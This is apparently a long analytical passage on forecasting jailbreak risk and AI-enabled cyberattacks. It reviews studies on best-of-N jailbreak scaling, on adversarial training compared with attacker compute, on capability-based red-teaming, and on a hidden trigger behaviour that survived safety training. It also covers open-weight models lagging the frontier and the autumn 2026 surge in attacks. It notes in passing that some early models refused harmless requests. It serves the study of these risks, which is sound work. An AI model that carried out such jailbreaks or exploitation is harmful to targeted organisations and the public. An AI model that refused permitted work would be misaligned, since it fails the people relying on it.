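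The direction of the errors also matters, because underestimating the risk gives a developer false confidence. The line through the riskiest requests underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is tiny and easy to compute. Being wrong by a factor of 50 about a one-in-a-billion event may not change any decision. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

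The main limitation is that the attackers in these experiments do not adapt. The test requests and the later ones come from the same source, so the forecast covers more attacks of the same kind. Real attackers, however, learn which requests work and write new ones like them. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with requests from actual use, which would help if attackers change slowly enough.

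The experiments also extend the line by at most a factor of 1,000. Popular models answer billions of requests a day, so a forecast from a test of 1,000 requests would have to extend it by a factor of at least a million. That is at least twice as far on a logarithmic scale, using a line fitted to ten points, though Jones and colleagues consider it only slightly more extrapolation because distances on that scale grow slowly. In one of their applications, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the length of the extrapolation.

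### Does success follow a power law?

Jones and colleagues ask how risk grows as people make more requests. Other researchers ask how it grows when an attacker repeats the same request, and in 2026 they disagreed about the answer.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, argue for a power law. They assume that the risk per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It follows that, for large numbers of attempts,

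H(N) ≈ H(n) × (n/N)^α

where H(n) is the share of requests that the model still refuses after n attempts and α is a constant. If 20% hold out after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 6% will hold out after 1,000.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The usual calculation had an error of 12.04 points. It treats the success rate observed for each request as exact, so if all 100 attempts at a request fail, it gives later attempts at that request a zero chance of success.

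The forecasts also show that rankings based on a single attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A defender who used first-attempt results to decide which attack to prepare for would have chosen the one that was weaker by the fifteenth attempt.

The error of 1.66 points, however, makes the method look more accurate than it is, because success rates near 100% leave little room for error. In one case, 1.3% of requests had still not succeeded after 1,000 attempts, while the forecast was 3.6%. The forecast missed by only 2.3 points but overstated the number of safe requests almost threefold. Of the 12 forecasts that Feng and colleagues report, nine put the success rate too low, two put it too high and one was exact. This suggests that resistance may collapse faster than a power law predicts.

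*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) offers one explanation. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, the model keeps refusing them for a very long time, and the number still refused falls as a power law. But a strong attack on a weak model may put every request at some minimum risk. The number still refused then falls exponentially, like the number of working light bulbs when each has the same chance of failing every day. In the paper's experiments, the decline was close to a power law for GPT-Turbo-4.5 under attack and much faster for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

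Biroli disputes both accounts. In experiments on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, very safe requests were rarer than the beta distribution implies, so the exponent α grows with the number of attempts instead of staying constant. For one model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the number of requests that have resisted every attempt by about a fifth when the exponent is 0.1, and by 99% when it is 2.

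Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the small number of requests in the test. Once nearly all of the 400 requests have succeeded, the average depends on the hardest one alone, and the chance that every attempt at a single request fails always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. When Biroli used random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential decline began later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. The explanation could also account for Halder and colleagues' results, since a stronger attack would need fewer attempts before only the hardest request remained. But their data are only consistent with this explanation and do not confirm it, and Biroli did not test large commercial models, where very safe requests may be more common.

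For a forecaster, the practical question is how far 100 attempts can be trusted. Biroli used data from up to 100 attempts to forecast the share of holdouts at up to 10,000, and compared the results with those from the beta distribution:

| Model | Typical error, Biroli's method | Typical error, beta distribution | Where the two forecasts separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 23% | 66% | After about 300 attempts |
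| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23% | 95% | Within a few hundred attempts |

(The percentages convert Biroli's errors, which are on a logarithmic scale, into how far off a forecast that is too high would be.)

So extrapolation with a fixed exponent can begin to fail at a few hundred attempts. This hardly matters for the smaller model, because by then fewer than one request in 1,000 has failed on every attempt, which is less than one request in the whole test. It matters more for models that take more attempts to jailbreak.

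No choice of curve completely removes the problem, because 100 attempts say little about risks far below 1%. Suppose that 30% of requests have held out for 100 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts depends on how risky those requests really are:

| Risk per attempt of the remaining requests | Share still holding out after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 27% |

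The dispute is about how to use the success rates of the other 70% as evidence. A developer who needs to know what happens at 1,000 attempts could avoid the dispute by running that many on a sample of the requests for which every attempt had failed.

Feng and colleagues and Biroli both assume that attempts are independent, so their curves describe an attacker that never learns from failure. In the test by Jain and colleagues, such an attacker lost all 36 contests, while one that learned won 13. A curve of any shape fitted to the first attacker's results would have predicted almost no risk from the second.

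## How attack and defence scale with compute and capability

The curves for repeated attempts describe a fixed model. But over several years, developers train larger models and spend more on making them robust, while attackers get more compute and better models. Researchers have studied these changes by measuring how much compute each side needs and comparing the capabilities of attacking and defending models.

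### Doubling both budgets

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) was the first large public study of computing budgets. It used two families of open-weight models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most experiments used classifiers that choose between two answers. The six classification tasks included recognising spam, telling whether a film review is positive and checking whether two passwords match. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, so nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. A seventh task tested whether chatbots refused harmful requests.

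Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, an attack that almost always fooled the smallest Pythia model fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Extra computing helped attackers much more predictably. Their odds of success grew roughly as

P/(1 − P) = b × Aᵐ

where P is the attack success rate, A is the attacker's computing, and b and m are constants.

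The defence was adversarial training, as in the image research, with 200 newly attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computing spent on adversarial training. Both scales are logarithmic, so a straight line means

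A₂ = k × Dˢ

where A₂ is the attack compute needed for 2% success, D is the defence compute, k is a constant and s is the slope. With a slope of 1, doubling D also doubles A₂, and an attacker who doubles its budget still succeeds 2% of the time. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the plot.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. Doubling the defence budget then raises the attacker's cost by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubles its budget has more than it needs for 2% success. If m is 1, the success rate rises like this:

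| Both budgets multiplied by | Compute needed for 2% success multiplied by | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 100 | 10 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 39% |

A forecaster who assumed that attackers would keep their old budget would expect a hundredfold increase in defence spending to reduce attack success to 0.2%, instead of the 17% in the table. The values of s and m are illustrative. The lower rows also assume that m stays constant, which Biroli's results on repeated attempts make doubtful.

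*Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, October 2024), an early reading of the data by one of the researchers, said that doubling adversarial training doubled the compute an attacker needed, which implies a slope of 1. The published slopes were lower, which is worse for defenders. Gleave was more worried that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack.

That comparison is between the compute used for a whole course of training and the compute used to attack a single input. A defender trains once, but an attacker who has to tailor every message uses more compute each time. On spam, for example, adversarial training that used 0.001% of a model's original training compute cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. Each attack used 0.0001%, so the defence took as much compute as ten attacks. A spammer who had to repeat the work for every message would soon use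 more compute than the defender, but one who could reuse a successful disguise might not.

### Larger models and the long run

The slope shows the effect of giving the same model more adversarial training. Developers can also move to a larger model. In Howe and colleagues' plot, larger models took more compute to attack when the same amount of compute was used for defence.

Suppose the slope is still 0.5, but a model ten times as large takes five times as much compute to attack. If a developer increases both model size and adversarial training tenfold, the attacker then needs 16 times as much compute, so a tenfold increase is no longer enough to keep up. The defender can therefore gain in the long run even though the slope for each model is below 1. Howe and colleagues expect the defender to gain in this way if the pattern continues.

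The pattern is well short of that point in the data, which stop at about 12 billion parameters, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Part of the advantage of size arises because attackers have to query the model, and each query to a larger model takes more compute. In the Qwen2.5 family, before adversarial training, attacks needed a similar number of steps whatever the model's size, so attacking larger models took more compute mainly because each step did. The plot also leaves out the compute needed to build the larger model, although a developer may want that model for other reasons. As Gleave pointed out, larger models are also more valuable targets, so attackers have reason to spend more on them.

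Adversarial training also protects best against the attack used in training. When Howe and colleagues changed the attack slightly, large models kept most of their protection and small ones lost much of it. When they changed it more, the protection did not carry over reliably at any size. An adaptive attacker would look for changes like these.

### A test with the rules fixed in advance

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used Howe and colleagues' public data to measure how the compute needed for defence grows with model size. Canale registered the method, analysis code and decision rule before looking at any outcomes, which prevents a researcher from running several analyses and reporting only the most striking. The registration also fixed what each possible result would mean, without predicting which would occur.

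The analysis assumes that

B = a × Nᵅ

where B is the defence compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% or less, N is the number of parameters, and a and α are constants. The model also had to stay at or below 10% at the next check and keep its ordinary accuracy within two percentage points. All the Pythia models learned from the same amount of text, so their original training compute is proportional to N. An exponent α below 1 therefore means that defence takes a shrinking share of the training budget.

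Under the decision rule, "scaling helps" if the whole interval for α is below 0.9, defence keeps pace if it is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the burden of defence is growing if it is above 1.1. Any other result is undetermined. The intervals are wider than the usual 95% ones because running eight analyses gives more chances of a misleading result.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Interval for the verdict | Verdict |
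|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (main analysis) | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | Scaling helps |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | Scaling helps |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | Undetermined |

On spam, the largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much defence compute. Defence compute was about 0.3% of the smallest model's original training compute and about 0.03% of the largest's.

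Howe and colleagues found that attack outpaces defence when both budgets grow and the model stays the same. Canale instead enlarged the model and limited the attacker to a fixed number of steps, so the two results don't conflict. An attacker with more steps might cancel the gain from the larger model. Canale's result supports the argument that larger models help defenders, but it doesn't change how attack and defence scale for any one model.

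The choice of training recipe mattered more than the task. When models had trained against a weaker attack, none reached the 10% target against the stronger one, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. The main recipe also varied with model size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. This may have overstated how much compute small models need for defence, and so made the exponent too low. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether this happened.

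Results from small models can also be misleading if the resources needed for defence have several components that grow at different rates. Suppose one component grows as N^0.5 and another as N^1.2, where N is model size, and the second makes up 1% of the total for the smallest model. Over a thousandfold increase in size, the total grows with an average exponent of about 0.62, similar to the result for spam. Over the next thousandfold increase, the average exponent is about 1.12. In the spam data, the exponent seemed to rise with model size, but this could have been chance.

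Canale also ran a pilot on larger Qwen2.5 models, mostly on problems that involve no attacker. One part tested whether safety training could remove a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. If the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour at every model size, but without that knowledge even 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Canale makes no claim about whether scaling helps or hurts the safety of today's leading models.

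### Attackers choose the cheapest attack

Measurements based on one attack can exaggerate the benefit of a larger model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computing three different attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. These are the results for two Qwen2.5 models, in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters | Increase |
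|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive | 20 | 400 | 20-fold |
| Intermediate | 16 | 39 | 2.5-fold |
| Cheapest | 8 | 23 | 2.8-fold |

A real attacker would use the attack that needs the least compute. Against the larger model, that attack takes about a seventeenth as much compute as the most demanding one. Testing only the most demanding attack would make the larger model seem far harder to break than the smaller one. As with payment fraud, blocking one method helps less when another still works.

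Extra training doesn't always make a model harder to attack either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an open model called Tulu 3 after successive stages of training. Within ten tries, the attack that used the least compute succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the next and 90% after the last, which produces the version developers normally release. In another model, extra safety training made two of the three attacks less successful but raised the third's success rate from 36% to 67%.

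### The capability gap

Attackers increasingly use AI models to write their attacks, so the capability of those models matters as well as the amount of compute. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers first undid the attacking models' training to refuse, then gave each one up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests and recorded the success rate of its best method.

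They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], the natural logarithm of the odds. The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets, and success fell sharply once the target was stronger than the attacker. For a typical target, the fitted curve is

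logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the two models are equally capable, the attacker succeeds 31% of the time. The formula for the attacker's success rate has the same form as the general version of Tullock's contest function, with exam odds in place of effort and an exponent of 1.73. If both models' exam odds change by the same factor, the success rate stays the same.

That property is partly an assumption, because it comes from the type of curve Panfilov and colleagues chose. But curves of that type fitted most targets well, and a curve they fitted only to attacks on Qwen2.5 models also closely matched the results against newer commercial models from Google and OpenAI.

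Suppose a company's chatbot scores 80% on the exam and the company plans to replace it with one that scores 90%. The best attacker in the study scored 62%. By the time the new chatbot is ready, however, attackers may have a model that scores 80%. The curve gives these success rates:

| Company's chatbot | Attacker's model scores 62% | Attacker's model scores 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Present one, scoring 80% | 9% | 31% |
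| Replacement, scoring 90% | 2% | 10% |

If the company ignores the attackers' progress, it will forecast that their success rate will fall from today's 9% to 2%. If the attackers do get the better model, the rate will be 10%. The new chatbot is still worth having, because attacks on the old one would then have succeeded 31% of the time. A forecast based on this curve therefore needs to estimate when attackers will have a model of a given capability, particularly an open-weight one.

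Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their exam scores, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect safety training was the reason. Some of these models were also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend, so a developer's safety effort can matter as much as capability.

Without those four models, capability explained 83% of the variation in robustness, against about 10% in the AI Security Institute's comparison. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions and included models with as few as one billion parameters, which probably made the effect of capability easier to see. Leading models from different companies vary less in capability and more in safeguards, so the curve may be a poor guide to which of them is safest.

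The curve is also unreliable for very low success rates. One success in 50 requests is already 2%, so 50 requests are too few to distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. The curve predicts a success rate of about 0.1% when the target is far stronger than the attacker (a gap below −3.5), but Panfilov and colleagues report only that success in that range did not exceed 20%.

An exam score is only a rough measure of attacking skill. Attack success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because attackers need to be persuasive. For prompt injection, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also treats more capable models as better attackers, but links their success to skill in other areas of cybersecurity. A model trained specifically to attack could do better than its exam score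 suggests.

Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. They treated a human expert as having a fixed exam score of 89.8%. But people learn from one jailbreak to the next and can use AI tools, so their attacking ability isn't fixed. The AI Security Institute's experts still jailbroke GPT-5.5 in 2026, although with six hours of work instead of 25 tries.

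### Do returns to computing shrink?

Whether attackers can keep up also depends on how much an advantage in computing is worth. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to those with the largest. They start from a scaling law for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

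L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

where C is the training compute. Only the first term can shrink, and ten times as much computing reduces it by 30%. Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, with one who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper computing and better algorithms. According to their formula, the leader's advantage in loss peaks after about three years. After ten years it has fallen by more than half, although the leader now spends over 300,000 times as much.

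Gundlach and colleagues limit this argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. If it also held for attack and defence, attackers with small budgets would close the capability gap, which could hurt defenders. But in a contest, each side looks for situations that the other handles badly, and a tiny difference in ability may decide the winner, as in a running race. The side whose compute grows faster might then keep pulling ahead. Even in contests, returns may shrink again as both sides approach perfect play and have fewer mistakes left to exploit.

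A small difference between high exam scores can mean a large capability gap. A model that scores 99.9% has ten times the odds of a right answer that a model scoring 99% has. By Panfilov and colleagues' definition, the gap between them is larger than the gap between models that score 62% and 90%. If the curve held at such high scores, the weaker model's attacks on the stronger one would succeed less than 1% of the time. Their data don't extend that far, and at that level a few mistakes in the exam could account for much of the difference in scores.

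### From classifiers to deployed systems

Howe and colleagues' classifiers resemble the filters companies place around their chatbots, so the results are relevant to one layer of a real defence. The researchers left combinations of defences to future work.

Their most powerful attack also relied on access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have with a commercial system. An attacker can prepare an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, but this is less reliable. When Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this with two open models, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests.

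Adding a second layer of defence changes both how often attacks succeed and how quickly that rate grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, and if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. If a larger budget doubles each layer's miss rate to 20%, and the mistakes are still independent, the share that gets past both quadruples from 1% to 4%. Exponents measured on single classifiers therefore can't be applied directly to a system with several layers.

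Most of the evidence on deployed models comes from measurements at a single point in time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models on two kinds of attack. The attack success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that a newer model from the same company can be easier to attack.

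The AI Security Institute measured the effort of attacking complete systems in expert hours, and FAR.AI estimated it in dollars, but a single figure for each system doesn't show how attack and defence scale. To measure that, researchers would have to attack the same system with several budgets, then repeat the test after the developer had spent a known amount on improving it. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for safety training, so outsiders would need their cooperation.

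## From attacker capability to actual cyberattacks

A model that can break into computers causes harm only when someone uses it to do so. Attackers have to get access to the model, learn how to use it, choose a target, get past its defenders and turn the break-in into money or some other advantage. Any of these steps can hold up the rest, so attacks may grow more slowly than test scores, or jump long after the scores do.

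### The trend in attacking skill

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) applies METR's time-horizon method to security tasks. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested its tasks on ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

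Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low limit AISI sets on how much text a model may read and write per task. AISI uses the limit to keep results comparable. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

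AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. But the model started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alert had no consequences. AISI says its results don't show how models would do against defended systems. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (December 2026) reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, in which the designers had planted no flaws.

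### How long defenders have to prepare

Nobody can monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so forecasters need to know when one will match the attacking skill of today's best closed model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

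In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the lag did not necessarily grow between July and October. Even within AISI's results, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on cyber ranges. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cybersecurity as a closed model from four months earlier. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, did far worse on a test of exploiting software flaws, achieving the most serious outcome on none of 41 tasks while the best closed models averaged 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

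During the lag, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before most attackers have anything as good. Suppose a software company needs two months to find and fix the flaws in its product, and its customers need three more to install the update. With a lag of six and a half months, they finish six weeks before most attackers catch up, but with a lag of four months, they finish a month after.

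Faster AI progress would not give defenders more time. At AISI's doubling rate, a model six and a half months behind can handle tasks about 38% as long as those the leading model can handle. If the doubling time halved, the figure would fall to 15%, but attackers would still get today's best abilities in six and a half months.

Several things could shorten the period:

- Open-weight developers may catch up faster, as AISI's figures for 2025 and 2026 suggest.
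- Attackers may get into closed models through jailbreaks or illegal resellers of access.
- A published repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

The Firefox result matters most for the argument about preparation because an attacker who can read a fix doesn't need a model good enough to discover the flaw. The lag between models therefore gives no protection, and the risk depends on how quickly users install the fix after it is published.

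Many defenders also lack access to the best closed models, so they may get no preparation period at all. But open-weight developers can lengthen the period for others by delaying the release of their weights. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it did more safety work.

### What holds attackers back

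An attack has many steps, and speeding up some of them may leave the others as the bottleneck. Suppose a ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, spends 10 hours getting into a company, 10 hours taking over its network, and 20 hours negotiating and laundering the money. If AI makes the first two steps ten times faster, each attack takes 22 hours instead of 40, so the gang can carry out about 1.8 times as many attacks.

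In October 2026, a criminal gang seems to have had more victims than it could handle. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that an American company agreed to pay a ransom, but the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. This is a single case, recounted by the head of a security firm.

Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes other forces that limit how much a gain in attackers' skill increases attacks. Attackers run out of easy targets. Each attempt may alert a defender, who can then block that method everywhere, so an attacker who knows of a valuable flaw that defenders haven't found has reason to exploit it sparingly. Some attackers fear retaliation, and one ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Government hackers may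 gain little from AI because they already have the technical skill and are limited mainly by intelligence about their targets.

These forces are weaker when AI speeds up all the slow steps together, makes each attack more likely to succeed, or gives skills to people who don't fear the consequences. Low prices can also weaken them. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 earns an attacker $50,000, or $50 per attempt on average. The attacker would lose $35 per attempt with Opus and make $4 with GLM. DeepSeek is less capable, but it would be profitable even if it succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts. Cheap models can therefore make it profitable to attack organisations that previously weren't worth the trouble.

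AI can also change which targets attackers can reach. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* (2026) attributes part of Japan's wave of attacks to AI removing the protection Japanese companies had when few foreign hackers could write Japanese.

### Attacking faster than defenders can repair

Suppose 500 new weaknesses appear each week in a country's computer systems. Every week attackers exploit 5% of the open weaknesses, and defenders repair another 5%. Victims also repair each weakness once it has been exploited. The number of open weaknesses then settles at 5,000, with attackers exploiting 250 a week. Now suppose AI makes attackers five times as fast, so they exploit 25% of the open weaknesses each week, while defenders still repair 5%.

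| Time | Weaknesses exploited per week (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Before | 250 |
| First week | 1,250 |
| Fourth week | 700 |
| Eighth week | 490 |
| Long run | 420 |

Attacks jump fivefold as attackers work through the backlog, then fall to about 1.7 times the old level. In the long run, the share of weaknesses that attackers reach first is

a/(a + d)

where a and d are the shares that attackers and defenders deal with each week. This is Tullock's contest formula again, with speed in place of effort. If defenders also became five times as fast, attacks would return to 250 a week.

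A forecaster who saw only the first month would badly overestimate the long-run level. Real attacks sometimes follow this pattern. A member of an expert panel told Golden Gate Institute that ransomware attacks rise sharply when a cheap new method appears and subside within a couple of weeks, once attackers have run out of vulnerable victims. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, has compared the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush.

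Some organisations may remain easy to attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many slow-moving companies, or "trailing-edge organizations", don't bear all the harm from attacks on them. If a company loses its customers' data, for instance, the customers suffer much of the harm. Small organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, may also be unable to afford better protection. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Such liability would give software makers more reason to secure their products.

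Even well-funded defenders are slow, because they risk more than attackers do when they use unreliable AI. Golden Gate Institute points out that attackers can try an unreliable AI system and discard it if it fails, while a retailer whose new security system mistakes a holiday rush for an attack could turn away millions of customers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a similar argument from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up.

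In its annual report, published six weeks later, the NCSC sounds more hopeful. It expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two views are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders later. But the NCSC adds that defenders will keep the advantage only with investment and disciplined use of AI, which trailing-edge organisations are the least likely to provide.

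### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September and again on 3 November, Martin reported that software companies were repairing flaws at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC announced, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements could be true if attacks rose markedly but by less than repairs. Still, anyone relying on official statements would have learned of the rise about two months after it began.

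The increase in breaches appeared sooner in Japan's figures. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the news site Nippon.com, the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate in October was about eight times as high.

Satter surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which help companies recover from attacks. Most reported large increases in October, though they measured them differently:

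| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | Average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe ones level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

These sources agree that attacks increased, but each gives an incomplete picture. The NCSC hears from organisations in many sectors, but it gave no figure for the rise. It also counts only attacks in which someone noticed the use of AI, and some of these may have replaced attacks that people would otherwise have carried out by hand. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the AI hacking tools now in use are easy to detect, and the NCSC warns that stealthier ones may follow.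 If they do, the number of recorded attacks could fall even as the total rises.

Japan's regulator counts breaches whether or not anyone knows how the attacker worked. Its figures cover personal data, so they omit attacks that only shut systems down. A break-in at one supplier may also lead several of its customers to file reports.

Security firms know their cases in detail but see only the victims who call them. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. A firm at full capacity can't record a further increase. Two firms may also count the same victim if one refers it to the other.

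Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned. A company can examine such accounts closely, but they exclude users it failed to catch and anyone using another developer's model. The number of bans can also rise because detection improves, as removals on social media can.

None of these counts measures harm. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level while its total rose. But in late October, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in a single theft, as much as 30,000 incidents costing $200,000 each. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including the difficulty of attacking and the extent of the damage. In October, the difficulty and the damage may have changed by very different amounts.

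The details of the autumn surge in attacks don't fit the explanation that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, although the timing does. Those two models appeared in April, and open-weight models trail by six or seven months. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, with tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability. Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that CrowdStrike, a security company, is tracking dozens of groups that hand decisions to AI, and that one of its analysts said many use older models. In one case, an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness at an Argentine healthcare organisation in 90 minutes.

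The surge therefore looks more like delayed adoption than new skill. Attackers already had capable models, which became cheap and easy to use once software let the models work unaided. A forecaster could not have predicted when that would happen from either AISI's trend or the open-weight lag.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. Word had leaked early, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before websites could install the patches. Satter reports that European governments took some of their sites offline.

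By 26 October, attackers had broken into deliberately vulnerable servers that a researcher had set up as decoys. But nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

Decoys can show that attackers are trying and that their method works on an unpatched server, but not how many real sites remained unpatched or whether anyone had broken into them. Five days is also too short to rule out break-ins, since a careful intruder might stay hidden for months. Even so, anyone forecasting only from the number of PHP websites and the skill of AI attackers would have predicted a much worse week. They would have missed that defenders had a patch on the first day and a strong reason to install it quickly.

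Their response caused disruption too, because the public can't use an offline government website whether or not a hacker took it down. Derek Johnson also mentions outages in the United States that seem to have come partly from the rush to repair flaws found with AI. Counting only successful attacks would make PHP look like a minor event so far and leave out these disruptions.

### Neil Johnson's Red Queen forecast

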